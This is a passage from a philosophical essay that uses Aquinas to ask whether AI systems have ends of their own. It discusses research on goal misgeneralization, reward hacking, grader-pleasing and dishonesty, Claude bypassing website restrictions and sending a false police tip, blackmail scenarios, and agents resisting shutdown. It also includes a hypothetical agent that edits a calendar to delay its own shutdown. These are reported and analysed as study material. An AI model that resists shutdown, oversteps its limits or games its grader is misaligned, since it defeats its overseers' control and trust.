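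These arguments apply to chip-making and training at least as well as to semen, since both processes only rearrange or transform matter. But they depend on the premise that understanding has no bodily organ. Anyone who thinks we understand with the brain will reject them for human beings as well as for machines. Aquinas's argument allows no exceptions, whereas *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025) argues only that insight into truth will probably remain beyond any adaptive physical system. On this view, a language model may extract a sound rule of inference from billions of pages, but it has no insight into the rule.

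His argument also implies that human parents cannot produce an intellect. In the next chapter he concludes that God creates each human soul directly. The soul contains no matter, so it cannot be made out of something else, and only God can make things from nothing. The parents supply a suitable body. So even if Aquinas is right, he has shown only that engineers cannot make an intellect, and God might still give one to something they built.

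In the same chapter, Aquinas says that a thing's end corresponds to its source, so a soul that comes directly from God reaches its perfection in knowing and loving God. If a machine had such a soul, its engineers could neither install nor remove that end.

### Could God give a machine a soul?

Alan Turing considered this possibility in the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test. Theological arguments did not impress him, but he replied to the objection that machines cannot think because they lack souls. He suggested that God could give an elephant a soul if he also improved its brain enough to serve the soul. In Turing's view, people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do, and would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates." *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the passage in full.

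Cutter develops this suggestion into an argument. He assumes that human beings have immaterial souls and that people will eventually build an AI that can do almost anything a typical human can, with an internal organization loosely resembling a human brain's. On those assumptions, he argues that the probability that some future AI systems will have souls is more than about 25 percent. He doesn't think anyone should be confident that they will.

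Cutter's first argument is an analogy. Suppose we met aliens made of green goo who had languages, governments and art. Few people who believe in human souls would dismiss the idea that the aliens had souls too. Cutter asks what relevant difference there could be between the aliens and an equally capable machine, given that neither has a human body. One might answer that people made the machine. He replies that scientists might one day assemble a human embryo molecule by molecule, and that the embryo would very plausibly receive a soul.

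His second argument is that a soul may come to any body that is fit for one. A human brain gives the soul detailed sensory information, lets it express subtle thoughts in action, and stores memories it can use in reasoning. A rock can do none of this, which would explain why rocks have no souls, but a machine could do all of it and so might be fit for a soul.

Aquinas would reject both arguments. Later in the second book of the *Contra Gentiles*, he says that an intellect can be the form only of a human body. He argues that the noblest form needs the most evenly balanced mixture of elements, which he thinks the human body has. He cites fine flesh and a keen sense of touch as signs of a sharp mind. If some other animal had an intellect, he says, its body would have to be of the same nature as ours, and it would belong to our species.

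Modern Thomists can hardly rely on this theory of mixtures, and some have moved away from its conclusion. *Thomistic Animalism* counts rational parrots, conversant donkeys and philosophically competent Martians as persons, if any exist, but all of these are animals. Aquinas has a better reason for insisting on an animal body: a human intellect takes its material from the senses and would gain nothing from a body without them. This comes close to Cutter's idea of fitness, but Aquinas and Cutter differ over whether a camera and a processor could do what an eye does, or whether sensation needs a living organ.

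A Thomist can also object that only a substance can have a soul, and a computer is only an aggregate. Cutter answers that our evidence for calling the aliens substances would be their intelligent behavior and coordinated parts, which a machine might share. This answer overlooks the evidence from the machine's materials. On Aquinas's view, a soul would have to replace the substantial form of the silicon, and nothing about a trained chip suggests that this has happened. Still, the iron in a person's blood keeps much of its ordinary chemistry, so the change might be hard to detect.

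Cutter proposes testing for souls by running the same program, with identical inputs, on two computers in the same physical state and checking whether the outputs differ. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that the machines have souls, and thinks that the outputs would differ half the time if they did and never if they did not. Different outputs would then make that person certain that the machines have souls, while identical outputs would lower the probability to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. The test's reliability depends on those assumptions, and hardware faults can also make outputs differ. The test also suits a soul that acts on matter as an extra force better than it suits Aquinas's soul, which is the form of the body.

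Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is much more dismissive than Cutter. It says that no computational system can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil." Cutter can agree with this claim if it is taken literally, since on his proposal God could create the soul and the engineers would only build the body. The proposal shows that Aquinas's account of where intellects come from is not enough to rule out a machine with a soul, though it gives a Thomist little reason to expect one.

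The source of a machine's ends, and the limits on them, would therefore depend on what kind of thing it was:

| Kind of thing | Source of its ends | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Its makers and users | What people can build or train it to do |
| Non-rational substance | Its own nature, besides any purpose people add | What is good for a thing of its kind, whether or not it is good for anyone else |
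| Rational substance | Its will, which seeks the good by nature and chooses particular goals | It can want only what it sees as good, but it can be mistaken |

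## Do trained AI systems have the ends their makers intended?

An artifact's ends come from its makers and users, within the limits of what people can build or train it to do. Those limits are easy to overlook with a bed, because a carpenter can see whether he has made one. A trained model's objective is much harder to check, because it is in the weights rather than in code that somebody wrote.

"Imposed" can therefore mean that a maker intended a thing to have an end, or only that he caused it to have one. A carpenter who hangs a door in a leaning frame gives it a tendency to swing open by itself, even though he wanted it to stay shut.

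Aquinas's rule in *Question Twenty-Two*, that a directed thing is inclined to what its director intends, doesn't allow for a door that lacks the inclination its maker intended. The rule is secure when the director is God, because on Aquinas's view God makes natural things from nothing, so no existing material can interfere.

Aquinas admits that nature sometimes produces "monsters" (deformed offspring), but in *The Principles of Natural Science* he blames the corruption of some natural principle, such as the seed. On his account, the inclination was right but something kept it from reaching its end. In a trained AI system, the inclination itself can be wrong, because the engineer knows what she wants the system to do but trains it on a score that she hopes will stand in for that.

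### How a score shapes a model

In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the picture on the screen (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

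A new network has random weights, so it presses buttons more or less at random and occasionally reaches the coin. A second part of the system, the critic, learns to predict how much reward is coming. When button presses lead to more reward than the critic predicted, the training program makes small changes to the weights that make those presses more likely. It repeats this many times. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

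The score depends only on what the network does in the training levels. It does not depend on why the network does it, so networks with quite different aims can earn the same reward:

| What the network heads for | Reward with the coin at the right-hand end | Reward with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 10 |
| The right-hand end of the level | 10 | 0, unless it hits the coin by accident |
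| The wall at the end | 10 | 0, unless it hits the coin by accident |

More training on the same levels would not favor one of these aims over another. Which one a network acquires depends on other things, such as which is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute for the intended aim to win when it relies on simpler features or comes up more often.

### The agents that ran past the coin

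When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were using it for something other than getting the coin. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

The researchers then made the end wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. So two parts of the same system had learned to track different things, and neither tracked the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied agents trained on the same game and found signs that their internal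 states did not represent the coin at all.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then put it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. During training, pursuing the color and pursuing the shape had earned the same reward. If the researchers had wanted the agent to seek yellow things, they would have counted the same behavior as a success.

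A third agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The keys were only a means to the reward, but the agent behaved as if collecting them were a final goal.

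These were small networks playing simple games, and the failure was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then found it wherever it was placed. Trainers can get the aim they want if they know which features to vary.

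### Narrow training with broad effects

The relevant features are harder to list for a language model, which may meet almost any situation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not warn the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

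In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehavior did not appear. The effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which a trainer would not notice by inspecting the code.

Betley and colleagues chose the bad behavior they trained into their model. In a follow-up, Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research let a model pick up bad behavior during training. They first gave it information about reward hacking, or scoring well by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to share its trainers' aims, and attempted sabotage, including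 in the code for the study itself. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, nobody had trained or instructed it to do these things.

### Pleasing the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. Developers intend high scores to indicate good work, but a model might come to pursue the scores themselves. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this as long as the grader gives high scores to the same outputs that the developers want.

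*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while the other learned the reverse. Neither style makes the code work better. If each copy then adopts the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

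The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the invented documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

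In another test, the model faced a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

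In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so late in training the model's honesty depended largely on the grader's apparent preference. A company that tested the late snapshot under the second condition would have found the model fairly honest.

This failure resembles the one in CoinRun, with the grader's approval in place of the right-hand end of the level. It is harder to fix because the grader assigns the reward, so researchers cannot separate reward from the grader's approval as easily as they can move a coin away from a wall. Højmark and colleagues therefore think a wider range of training tasks may not be enough. Their results cover snapshots that OpenAI trained without safety measures, mostly on coding tasks, so they do not measure how often a released model behaves this way.

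### Unintended actions on real websites

Some failures have occurred outside experiments designed to produce them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

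According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

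A model that gets around a paywall to find the data someone asked for is still pursuing the end it was given, but it has ignored a limit on the means. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it assessed earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents. It called Claude's actions misaligned but found that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been set. In some cases, they tried to stop the task.

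But people rarely want a result by any means. Someone who hires a locksmith to get into her house does not want him to break through the neighbor's wall, though she would not think to say so. If the intended end includes such limits, the model had only part of it. Anthropic's report describes selected cases and gives no rates, so it is evidence that a leading company's models do such things, but not of how often.

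### Training on written principles

Developers also succeed in shaping models on purpose. To check their method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Their test on short programming problems identified the chosen authority every time. The other three tests also identified the grader and the leadership, but there the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Training had moved this version toward its intended aim, but not all the way.

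Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to improve a model's conduct much more broadly. They tested it in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The researchers trained the model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent.

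Giving reasons worked much better than only showing the right behavior. Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered this only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material. Conversations in which the AI advises users about their own dilemmas did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. This is good evidence of deliberate shaping, because the model learned from one kind of situation and behaved better in another.

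Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so the models had not fully adopted the character the researchers described. Anthropic has since published case studies of other failures, in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

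Makers can therefore give a model roughly the tendencies they want in many situations, but they cannot be sure they have succeeded. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what is possible rather than what engineers can achieve, but it is a problem for a Thomist who takes "imposed" to mean "intended".

### An error of art?

Aquinas discusses failed intentions in *The Principles of Natural Science* because some early philosophers thought monsters showed that nature has no ends. He replies that art has ends and still goes wrong, as when a grammarian writes incorrectly or a doctor prescribes the wrong drink. An error is possible only where there is an end to miss.

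A Thomist can say the same about training. Langosco and colleagues were looking for the failure, but suppose a company trained an agent the same way in order to collect coins. The agent's run to the right would be an error only because the company wanted the coin, and the error would be in the company's work. On this view, the agent has no standards of its own to violate.

Aquinas's account of how artisans err fits AI training badly. He says that an artisan errs when he does not act according to his art, but Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its trainers have specified the reward perfectly. The trainers may have followed every rule of their art, and the art may not have enough rules. Aquinas leaves room for this. He says that an artisan deliberates only insofar as his art falls short of certainty, and training still falls far short of it. Kutasov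 and colleagues, for example, tried many versions of their training data and admit that they do not fully understand why some worked better than others.

Calling the aim an error also explains only how the aim arose. If a doctor prescribes a poison by mistake, the mistake is his, but the poison still has a dependable power to kill. The agent likewise has a dependable tendency to run right, and a Thomist still has to classify that tendency.

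### Chance or tendency?

Aquinas says that what happens outside the intention of an end happens by chance, which might seem to cover any aim that a trainer did not intend, but he excludes whatever happens always or in most cases. For example, if a stranger comes to town and happens to bathe there, his bathing is a matter of fortune, but it would not be if he bathed there every time he came.

By this standard, the agent that ran through the wall 114 times out of 114 did not do so by chance. Training produced such an agent repeatedly, so that was not chance either. The late o3 snapshot's preference for the grader is also too regular to be chance. Chance better describes isolated blunders, and some AI failures may be no more than that. Anthropic researchers ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether failing systems will pursue unintended goals or take nonsensical actions that serve no goal.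 The false police tip could be either, because a single case does not show a pattern.

Aquinas goes on to argue that whatever happens always or in most cases happens for the sake of an end. Someone who believes that machines have ends of their own could use this against him by arguing that, since the agent always runs to the right and nobody intended it to, running to the right must be the agent's own end.

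This argument would prove too much. A water clock with a badly made outlet runs fast every day, but running fast is not an end of the clock. Aquinas is arguing about what happens by nature, and the natural tendency in the clock belongs to the water. The regular error comes from that tendency and the shape of the outlet. Similarly, the agent's behavior comes from the natural powers of the chip and the arrangement that training left in it.

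The best Thomist answer is therefore that the trainers imposed the agent's tendency in the causal sense. Whether or not they intended the tendency, they caused it by putting every coin on the right.

This answer has a weakness, because being caused by a maker does not distinguish artifacts from natural things. God caused the stone to be heavy, but the stone's tendency to fall is still its own. A Thomist who relies on the causal sense has to add that trainers, unlike God, only rearrange something already complete. The claim that artifacts have only imposed ends then depends almost entirely on the claim that they have no substantial form.

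A stricter Thomist might deny that running right is an end. Aquinas holds that anyone who directs a thing to an end must know the end, and nobody knew of this one. The tendency would then be like the way Tarzan's fallen hammock blocks water, which serves no one's purpose. On this view, every end an artifact has is still one that somebody intended. But a discussion of ends in this sense would leave out the tendencies that worry Bostrom, through which a machine could do great harm.

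### What behavior cannot show

Tarzan's living hammock needs constant pruning, which is a sign that the vines have ends apart from his. Developers also have to keep correcting their models, which raises the question of whether the models' lapses are a sign that they too have ends apart from their makers'.

The blackmail experiments look especially like vines growing back. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training did not cover such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned earlier from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they report that the model behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

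The tendency to blackmail that showed through the model's later training was itself imposed by earlier training. A vine grows whether or not anyone has tied it into a hammock, whereas a chip without the model's weights has no tendency to blackmail anyone. The science fiction writers did not intend to train a machine, and Anthropic did not want a blackmailer, but together they produced the tendency. A model's resistance to its makers is therefore weak evidence that it has an intrinsic end, and its obedience is equally weak evidence that it has none, since a well-trained dog obeys and still has ends of its own.

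Experiments can still show what guides a model's behavior. Højmark and colleagues showed that the late o3 snapshot was following the grader in cases where its behavior alone fitted several explanations. But their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake (a final goal, in Bostrom's terms) from one that seeks it to protect some other aim (an instrumental goal).

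Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This is strong evidence that the representation helps control what the model does. A Thomist would accept this evidence and still ask whether the tendency belongs to the model by nature, as growth belongs to a vine. The answer depends on whether the chip and its weights form a single substance, which none of these experiments set out to test.

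## Why might a machine with no end of its own protect itself or seek resources?

An AI agent that stops someone from deleting it looks like a living thing defending its life. Aquinas would expect this of a wolf, because he holds that everything in nature tends to go on existing. If a machine has only imposed ends, its behavior must have some other explanation.

### The natural tendency to continue

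Aquinas describes this tendency in *The Tendency to Good and the Will*, the disputed question that also contains the arrow and the stone. An objector argues that not everything tends toward good, because existence is the only good everything can have, things already have it, and nothing tends toward what it already has. Aquinas replies that "whatever has being desires its continuance." He uses "desires" for any inclination, so this applies to air and stones as well as to animals. Even the damned in hell, who wish they did not exist, are no real exception, because they want non-existence only as an end to their misery.

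On this view, the silicon in a chip tends to remain silicon, but it has no more natural tendency to keep a particular set of weights than iron has to remain a knife. The silicon's natural tendency therefore cannot explain why a trained model would resist deletion.

### The saw and the house

Aristotle's *Physics* II.9, which Aquinas discusses in lecture 15 of *The Principles of Natural Science*, offers a different kind of explanation. Some things are absolutely necessary because they follow from prior causes. An animal must be able to die because of what it is made of, and day must follow night because of the sun's motion. Other things are necessary only if some later result is to come about. Aquinas calls this necessity "by supposition," and modern writers usually call it hypothetical necessity.

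Aquinas's example is a saw, which must be iron if it is to cut. (Strictly, it only has to be hard.) Nothing about iron requires anyone to make a saw. Aquinas says that the necessity is in the matter, but the reason for it is in the end.

Aquinas uses a house to show what goes wrong if we leave out the end. He says its parts are where they are in order to shelter people from heat and rain, though he accepts that a house would not stand well with them in any other order. Some people left out this end and thought a house has its shape because heavy stones stay at the bottom, lighter earth rises above them, and timber, the lightest, ends up in the roof.

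He compares a builder's reasoning to a proof, with the end in place of the premise. The builder starts from the house and works back to the stones and tiles it requires. The requirement runs in only one direction, since stones can exist without a house.

### A week of deliveries

Fourie uses hypothetical necessity to explain instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of a further goal. He argues from Aristotle, but a Thomist can borrow this part of his account because Aquinas finds the same necessity in natural and artificial things.

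Suppose a furniture store has 500 deliveries to make by Sunday night, and it tells an AI agent to get as many as possible done on time. This is the imposed end. Drivers call in sick and customers change their plans, so the agent must reschedule the deliveries every morning, and nobody else at the store can do it. Given the end, the length of the job and the conditions at the store, it is hypothetically necessary for the agent to keep running all week.

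On Tuesday the agent reads in the maintenance calendar that a technician will shut down its server from Wednesday to Friday. It predicts 480 on-time sofa deliveries if it keeps running and 310 if it doesn't. If it can edit the calendar and always takes whichever action leads to the most on-time deliveries, it will move the shutdown to the following week. Nobody told the agent to protect itself, and it delays the shutdown only because that gets more sofas delivered on time.

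The same reasoning applies to resources. In Fourie's example, training rewards long-range planning, and people then use the system where resources are scarce. Acquiring them can become necessary even though no designer made it a goal. Fourie does not regard this as a malfunction, since the system is doing what its end requires.

Fourie thinks that behavior resembling an instrumental goal can also arise by coincidence. He cites Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market and happens to meet a debtor, who repays him. Both men had come for other reasons. Similarly, suppose the store's servers shut down any program that has been idle for an hour, and the agent checks the traffic every half hour. The servers will never shut the agent down, and someone reading the logs might think it was keeping itself alive. But if the store changed the rule for idle programs, this agent would not look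 for another way to stay on, whereas the agent that moved the maintenance date might.

Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals, because they cannot fully eliminate them. Nobody can foresee every coincidence, and hypothetical necessity will keep producing such goals as long as machines are given long tasks in changing conditions. This argument is convincing about instrumental goals in general, but less so about any particular one. The store chose the end, the length of the job and most of the conditions, so it could have removed the agent's need to stay on by training a human dispatcher to take over on Wednesday. Fourie himself suggests shortening the period over which a system plans. If the agent's job had ended on Tuesday night, the shutdown would not have interfered with it.

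### From a need to a goal

Hypothetical necessity explains what an end requires, but not why a machine would act to get it. A saw has to be hard, but a smith chooses the iron for it. A water clock needs water, but it does nothing to get more and stops when the water runs out.

The delivery agent could act on its need only because it knew about the shutdown, had access to the calendar and chose actions by their effect on deliveries. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly attributes self-preservation in AI agents to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. A saw has none of these, so being an artifact is not enough to make something protect itself.

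Even an agent that has reasons to seek resources may not act on them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The store could likewise give its agent a second end, such as leaving the technician's calendar alone. The agent might not respect this limit, since Claude sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites.

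Many useful conditions are also not strictly necessary. For example, the agent could write instructions for the rest of the week or copy itself to another server. Bostrom points out that software able to make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. He thinks keeping its final goals would usually matter more to it.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things, including self-preservation and resources, would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, even if they are not indispensable. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This applies even to an agent that does not value its own survival, as long as it has a goal that it could do more to achieve by continuing to exist.

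### Does instrumental convergence follow?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that we can infer what an agent will pursue from what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. A superintelligence that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

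He then uses decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent, Sia, would do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome gets a number for how much she wants it, and no outcome is more likely than another to get a high number. If Sia has to make a single choice between allowing a shutdown and resisting it, she is equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. One is toward acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with a guaranteed outcome is how strongly Sia desires that outcome. The value of a coin flip between two outcomes is the average of two such desires, and averages vary less. If desires are normally distributed, the spread for the coin flip is √(½² + ½²), or about 71 percent, of the spread for a guaranteed outcome. The coin flip is therefore less likely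 to be either the best or the worst of three or more options.

Sia is also biased toward keeping more choices open. Suppose a game offers her a different prize each day for ten days, and ends when she takes one. The chance that she most wants the first prize is one in ten, so she will probably wait.

Gallow also finds that in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, because a later self with different desires might choose something she doesn't want now. This supports Bostrom's prediction that agents will tend to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims could be true, because an agent might often have good reason to do something that rationality does not require.

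Gallow shows that a bias toward having more choices can conflict with a bias toward staying alive. He imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

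Thorstad raises a related problem for a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model shutdown as a state an agent cannot leave, and prove that for most ways of assigning rewards, the best choice tends to keep more options open. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the ways of counting sheep are so alike, then the number of options does not reliably predict what an agent will do.

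These arguments matter less when people know a machine's end. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals, and they regard the issue as open. The store didn't pick its agent's objective at random. Hypothetical necessity also starts from a definite end, so a Thomist has no reason to begin with a random one. If the agent really is trying to make as many deliveries as possible by Sunday, its reason to stay on is easy to predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the compatible point that convergence on power may predict little unless we know something substantial about an agent's final goals.

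Resources raise the further question of how much is enough. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes success more probable:

P(success | first action) > P(success | second action)

Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent will rarely face that choice. The case for danger depends on extreme resources being almost always better than moderate ones, and Sharadin says this is false for many goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, a dollar is as good as a million. A furniture store that can make all its deliveries with thirty vans would not benefit from three thousand.

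Bostrom had already considered an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check and recheck their number and whether they met the specifications. Each check would slightly raise the probability of success, so if the agent gave up nothing to acquire resources, it might never stop acquiring them. This is a good reply to the claim that more resources add nothing, but it depends on the agent giving up nothing to get them. Someone who wants gum right now would lose time by gathering a million dollars first. A limited task with a deadline therefore gives an agent much less reason to seek extreme resources than an open-ended task does.

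### An experiment on self-preservation

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in 142 simulated workplace scenarios. In each, a simulated human gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The agent learns from its tools how the decision will affect it. The researchers count any attempt by the agent to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason.

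The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 trials, and in 70 percent of those cases the human did not get the outcome they needed. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the main scenarios, the rate was highest, at 69 percent, when agents were asked to give up access or computing power. This is evidence that agents hold on to resources they already have, but not that they seek more.

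Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who or what it would affect:

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10% showed self-preservation | 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes |
| Accept a cost cut | 51% resisted when it would remove the agent | 64% resisted when it would remove an ordinary tool |
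| Take a knowledge test | 5% deliberately answered wrongly when the score had no such consequence | 24% when a high score meant replacement and deletion |

The clinic's notes and the ordinary tool fit Fourie's account well, because the agents protected things the work seemed to need, whether or not these were part of the agents. The knowledge test is harder to interpret, because an agent might avoid deletion to keep working, but it might also be imitating the many people and fictional characters in its training text who want to live.

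The agents' stated reasons suggest that both explanations may be needed. Agents cited their own fate in 37 percent of self-preservation cases and the task in 30 percent. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restriction, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 percent of all trials to 3 percent, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12 percent. When the researchers instead made the work less likely to fail without the agent, the task cases fell by about half, but the own-fate cases did not change. If agents protected themselves only because the task needed them, this second change should have reduced both. This evidence is limited because an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

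A Thomist can accept that some of this behavior has nothing to do with the task. If a model learned to preserve itself from text written by people, who naturally want to live, that tendency would be imposed, like the tendency to blackmail.

Critics of such experiments think the scenarios themselves may produce the behavior. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and objects that both relied on artificial crises with explicit cues about the model's goals. In one of them, a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

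Zhang and colleagues answer part of this criticism by changing one pressure at a time and checking what agents did with their tools. But their main scenarios still combine several pressures toward self-preservation, and the simulated human says nothing after handing over the decision. They also count giving the decision back to the human as delay, although many employers would welcome it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43 percent of its cases. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what changes the behavior than of how often it happens in ordinary use.

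They also test Fourie's advice to manage instrumental goals by changing a system's circumstances. In the 12 scenarios that the researchers varied, replacing deletion with restriction cut the rate at which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome from 24 percent to 12 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate fell by 39 percentage points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed whichever pressure they lowered.

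## Does the view make AI look safe or dangerous, and who answers for its ends?

On the Thomist view, an AI agent that delays its own shutdown does not want to go on living, because it has no will and so does not want anything. *AI Has No Soul — and Never Will*, in the National Catholic Register, bases its argument for this premise on the Catechism of the Catholic Church, which treats intellect and will as powers of a spiritual soul that God creates directly. It concludes that because no company can create such a soul, no AI system can think, choose or be free, however useful its results are. People who accept that machines have no will disagree about whether they could be dangerous.

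### No will, no threat?

Some conclude that fears of rogue AI are confused, a view that Mullins (2025) describes and then rejects in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*. Its defenders say that technology cannot produce self-awareness and that machines do what people program them to do. Mullins quotes Wang (2023), who argues that machines cannot threaten us because they are not aware of themselves and have none of the emotions that depend on such awareness. Without these, Wang thinks, nothing inside a machine drives it to dominate. He also quotes Tredinnick and Laybats, who make the milder claim that people vastly overstate the current threat. These arguments don't depend on Aquinas, but Costa reaches a similar conclusion from Thomist premises, since he thinks that no machine could have the intellect that the films give it.

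People who find the Thomist view reassuring are right to dismiss the spiteful machines in many films. A machine without a will cannot resent its makers or enjoy power, so a Thomist considers a spiteful machine impossible. "It only does what it is told" also fairly describes a route planner whose objective fits on one line of code.

But Wang assumes that a machine must wish to dominate before it can do serious harm. The delivery agent that moved its own maintenance date had no such wish, but still overrode the technician's plans because that got more sofas delivered. The claim about programming is also much less accurate for trained models, which can acquire aims that nobody intended.

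### The Planet of the Snakes

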